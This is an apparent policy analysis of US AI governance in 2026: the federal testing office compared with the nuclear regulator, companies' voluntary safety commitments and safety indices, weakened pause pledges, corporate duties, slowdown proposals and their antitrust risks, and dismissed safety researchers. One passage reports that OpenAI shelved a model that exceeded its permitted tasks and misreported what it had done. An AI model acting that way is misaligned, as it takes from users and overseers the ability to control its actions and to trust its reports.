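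Less than two weeks before the letter, Trump had signed an order that gave no authority for compulsory licences. The two actions are legally consistent, because the order limited only its own section on frontier models and left existing powers alone. In practice, though, the letter makes the voluntary review less voluntary, because a developer may now share a model with the government for fear of receiving a similar letter. Developers may also choose to share less, in case the testers find something that officials could use to suspend a model.

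The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, which counts against the view that officials singled out Anthropic for punishment. However, the export controls were harsher than the delay.

The legal force of these actions varies widely:

| Action | Who has to obey | What happens to those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the testing office | No company has to sign one | Nothing in law |
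| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Companies may decline the review without penalty |
| White House Accord | Nobody | No penalty for breaking a pledge |
| Export control letter | Anthropic | Fines, and prison for deliberate violations |
| Pentagon's removal of Claude | The Pentagon, and its contractors in their Pentagon work | Contractors could lose business |

Both binding measures applied to a company that had angered the administration. They show that the government can stop a frontier model quickly when it wants to, as theories that stress state power over companies would predict.

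### How the office compares with the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees civilian uses of nuclear material, including reactors, but not weapons. It is a useful comparison because most American nuclear power companies, like AI companies, work for profit.

| | Federal AI testing office | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal footing** | The Commerce Department set it up, and no law defines its duties | Congress created it by law in 1974 |
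| **Leadership** | An acting director, who also runs NIST | Up to five commissioners, whom the Senate confirms for five-year terms |
| **Budget** | About $15 million this year | A little under $1 billion a year, mostly from fees that licence holders pay |
| **Staff** | Probably a few dozen | Roughly 2,500 to 2,800 |
| **Before a product is used** | Developers may offer a model for testing | A reactor can't operate without a licence |
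| **Inspection** | Only with the developer's agreement | Inspectors work full-time at every nuclear power station |
| **Penalties** | None | Fines of more than $350,000 a day per violation, and orders to shut down |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has more than 60 times the testing office's budget. The United States has about 95 working power reactors, so the NRC's budget comes to roughly $10 million per reactor, though some of it pays for work on nuclear material used in medicine and industry. At that rate, the testing office's whole budget would pay for regulating one or two reactors.

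Transformer's figure of $15 million includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. The American office's regular budget is only $10 million, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its own AI testing institute, according to ABC News. Britain's institute also has more than three times the staff. Neither office has direct power to regulate, but the British one seems to have more influence across government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Closeness to political leaders can therefore help a testing office if those leaders want to hear its findings.

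The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill, would define the US testing office's duties in law and raise its budget to $20 million. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million and let the office license independent auditors. Even $100 million is only about a tenth of the nuclear regulator's budget.

Money and legal powers don't guarantee strict regulation. In late 2001 the NRC suspected that parts of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio were cracking. Its staff drafted an order to shut the reactor by the end of the year, but the NRC let the owner run it until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a major reason for the delay was to spare the owner financial harm. The owner later paid a $5.45 million fine.

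The law has not fully protected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from presidents either. The law that created it allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, who said he was fired without cause. A month earlier, Trump had ordered the commission to decide on new reactor licences within 18 months and to rewrite its rules. His order listed AI among the industries that needed the extra electricity.

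Trump can push the NRC to grant licences faster, but a reactor owner still needs a licence, and only Congress can remove that requirement. By contrast, officials could end most of the AI office's testing programme without a vote in Congress.

### Capture, favouritism and political control

These episodes involve different problems, although people often use "capture" for everything that goes wrong between governments and AI companies. The White House Accord comes closest to capture by the industry, because a company's chief executive drafted it. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the testing office enough money to hire its own experts, so that officials needn't rely on what companies tell them. It could also make officials publish the drafts they receive from companies. Ethics rules on officials' shareholdings would help less, since Zuckerberg's influence on the accord didn't depend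 on officials owning shares.

Officials can favour particular companies even when the industry as a whole gains nothing. If they suspended Anthropic's models but tolerated the same weakness in a competitor's, the competitor would benefit while companies across the industry learned to fear the government. The remedy is a general rule rather than more money for testing. The rule would apply the same test to every developer above a certain size, require written reasons for each decision and allow a quick appeal to a court. Anthropic's draft bill offered companies some of this protection, but it made dangerous models too hard to block.

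Political control means that elected leaders or their staff can direct a regulator's findings, whoever benefits. Burns's removal and the pause in publishing fit political control better than capture, because OpenAI had asked for a stronger office and a Republican senator wanted its findings published. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would make interference harder. But voters elect presidents partly to direct the government, so the case for independence is stronger for the test results than for decisions about how to act on them.

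These remedies can work against one another. A director with a fixed term is harder for a president to bully, but also harder to remove if they become too friendly with the industry. Moving the office closer to the White House could give its experts more influence over companies but also make favouritism easier. A duty to publish test results, with dangerous details removed, has fewer of these drawbacks. Such a duty would have let outsiders check in June whether the office's tests supported taking Anthropic's models offline.

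## What AI companies do when safety costs them money

AI companies had made promises to a president before the White House Accord. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies gave the Biden administration eight voluntary commitments. They agreed, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model files from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content.

### Audits of voluntary promises

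Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company paid outsiders for reporting flaws. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%.

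The companies did worst on protecting model files from theft, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. This is odd if profit drives their conduct, because a frontier model is among the most valuable things a company owns. Many companies probably have such protections but don't describe them, since the details would help thieves and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A few of the sixteen barely develop models, and Meta, one of the eleven, was giving its model files away. So a zero can mean that a company broke its promise, kept it without writing about it, or made a promise that made little sense for that company.

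High scores are hard to interpret too, because many of the questions concern things that cost a large company little, such as reporting a model's limitations or supporting AI education. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether companies had changed anything because of their promises.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sent them a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.3 is an A+.

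| Company | Overall score | Safety policy | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The index partly reflects its publisher's own campaigns, though only in two of its 37 indicators. One gives companies credit for answering the institute's questionnaire, and the other for endorsing a 2025 statement, which the institute organised, against building superintelligence for now. A bigger weakness is that the institute had to assume the companies' official reports were true. Some findings are still specific enough to matter. For example, OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing a model only after it had been widely used inside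 the company, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group.

The wide spread of scores suggests that profit alone doesn't determine how careful a company is. Anthropic and xAI sell access to large models in the same market, but their scores are two whole grades apart. The index can't show whether state ownership would help, because it covers no government laboratories.

### Promises that depend on rivals

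In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to what its models could do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would need stronger protections against misuse and theft. It promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time.

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company now divides its safeguards into those it will adopt regardless of what other companies do and those it recommends for the whole industry.

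The company argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if careful developers stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this situation hasn't yet arisen. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards without government help. It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", so by its own account politics contributed to the weaker promise.

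Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. It weakened its promises about future models, including one to secure them against theft by foreign governments. The old promise was also less firm than it looked, because from October 2024 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

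Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's weaker policy at first but came to think that an honest, weaker policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have meant a pause. But a public promise makes it embarrassing to go ahead with a dangerous model, and Anthropic gave up some of that pressure.

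Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, in which case it will match those safeguards. Neither condition covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the most dangerous case in the race models. In other situations, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, would announce the decision, and would still keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI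 companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

These changes are good evidence that competition weakens safety promises, because some of the companies gave competition as their reason. The role of profit in that competition is less clear. Anthropic argues that it would lose influence over how the industry develops AI, and a state laboratory could make the same argument about a foreign rival. President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 after his advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build one too.

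### What directors owe to shareholders and the public

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's main business. The law requires directors to balance profit against the public interest but doesn't specify which takes priority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this form permits directors to put the public first but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so a member of the public harmed by a reckless release can't use this law. The shareholders must own at least 2% of the company's shares, or $2 million of them if the company is listed and that is less.

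The form therefore protects careful directors from angry investors more than it restrains careless ones. Anthropic added its trust to make careful directors more likely. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the special class of shares that gives the trust its power. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might pay less for the stock because of the company's public duties. Any such discount did not stop Anthropic from selling shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation.

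OpenAI's structure has changed more. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 it raised money through a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. The subsidiary capped investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The directors had the legal authority to remove him but couldn't run the company without its employees, many of whom expected to sell valuable shares soon.

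OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the profit caps and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors, though it owned only about a quarter of the stock. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have challenged the deal, let it go ahead on conditions. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors must disregard shareholders' returns and consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that very advanced AI benefits humanity. The foundation's safety committee can also stop a release.

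As written, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance interests. But when the new structure began, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Most of the foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, so the foundation would also lose money if a release failed or came late. There is no public record of the safety committee overruling the company's managers, which could mean that the managers have been careful or that the committee has been reluctant to act.

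### A cancelled release and a delayed training run

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within the tasks it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

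Cancelling the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI a month or two of sales from a better model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new model to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

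Customers also have good reason to avoid a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so releasing it might have hurt business. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a company sacrificing profit for safety than it first appears. A harder test would be a model that customers liked but that endangered other people, for example by making cyberattacks easier.

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to make its model files harder to steal and its models more reliable in following human intentions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay could grow if the company isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others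 from the teams that build its models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, adding more than $100 billion to its value. A one-day rise could have many causes, including hopes that Amodei's proposals for regulation would help the company, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that shareholders force companies to rush. The delay may also have cost Anthropic little in immediate sales, because it went on selling its existing models. The larger risk is that a rival will use the six weeks to get ahead, and nobody can measure that yet.

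Anthropic plans to do much less on its own than it proposes for all companies. Amodei's plan would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, but Nolan notes that Anthropic itself will try a wait of only 14 days. One would expect this difference from a company afraid of falling behind, although a company that wanted credit for caution without slowing down much might do the same.

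Some safety advocates aren't convinced. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable successors. In Mowshowitz's reading of the IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A month later Amodei asked Congress to limit it. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants a limit that applies to every company and expects to race its rivals until there is one.

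### Slowing down together

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Many signatories probably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, which makes the letter more credible, but it didn't commit their employers to anything.

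Amodei called for a slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarises his plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic promised to do the first part unilaterally and has begun working with such evaluators. Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

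The leaders had already said they would accept a pause, but the Future of Life Institute points out that their support depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. The leaders didn't say what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

Even an agreement among American companies could be illegal. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). If the companies did agree to improve their products more slowly, subscribers would get less for their money.

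The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. Claiming that an agreement protects safety isn't much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society said prevented dangerous work. Courts have reason to be suspicious of such arguments, because an agreement to slow down can delay safety improvements as easily as dangerous products. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting guilt.

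The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Each company may decide on its own to slow down, and saying so in public doesn't establish a conspiracy. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition. This gives AI companies a legal reason to ask Congress to limit the pace of development instead of agreeing on a limit themselves. A request for regulation therefore doesn't prove that a company is avoiding action it could take with others.

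Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Competition law is an obstacle that comes from private ownership, since no such law applied when Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on missiles. But Congress could remove that obstacle with one statute, and companies wouldn't need an exemption to follow a slowdown that Congress imposed.

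### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, eleven days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

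The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI has good reasons to protect its secrets, including the risk that thieves could use them, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see what the researchers sent, what the rules allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety.

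The dispute matters beyond OpenAI because outside evaluators depend on employees who will speak frankly to them. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. OpenAI was one of only two companies in the Future of Life Institute's index that had published a whistleblowing policy, although the experts thought its record fell short of that policy.

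Government programmes have punished dissenters too. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance after proceedings in which the charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He lost most of his influence on nuclear policy as a result.

### Why companies ask for regulation

The companies may be making these requests because they are caught in a race. Each would accept a limit that bound everyone, but none wants to stop first, as in the example of two developers deciding whether to test. Or they may want rules that help them against competitors.

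The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the second case, comparing Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs. It argues that developers of open models would suffer most if the government could block models that failed safety tests. It quotes the technologist Arnaud Bertrand, who summarized Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition". Burke's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* also asks what the two companies had to gain from their warnings when both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

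Amodei had answered this charge in August. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said that whether regulation leads to capture depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. Outsiders can check this claim because the two explanations predict different behaviour.

| Evidence | If companies are caught in a race | If companies want rules that favour them |
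|---|---|---|
| **Who bears the cost of the rules they propose** | Mostly the companies with the strongest models | Mostly small competitors and developers of open models |
| **What they ask for in private** | The same rules as in public | Weaker rules for themselves than in public |
| **What they do with a clear lead** | Use it to slow down | Use it to pull further ahead |
| **What they do once a rule passes** | Accept strict enforcement | Seek exemptions or lenient inspectors |

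The evidence so far is mixed. A company can sincerely want to limit the AI race and still try to write the limit in its own favour. Amodei's November plan would burden companies like his own most, but Anthropic's earlier draft bill, which let auditors certify themselves, was weaker than the company's public position.

How a company behaves when it is far ahead would be especially informative, because it can't blame its rivals for its haste. Anthropic has promised to delay a very capable model if it has a clear lead, but it decides for itself whether it has one. Outsiders can't check, because companies don't reveal everything about their unreleased models. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to check, if the company lets them compare its unreleased models with its rivals' and publish what they find.
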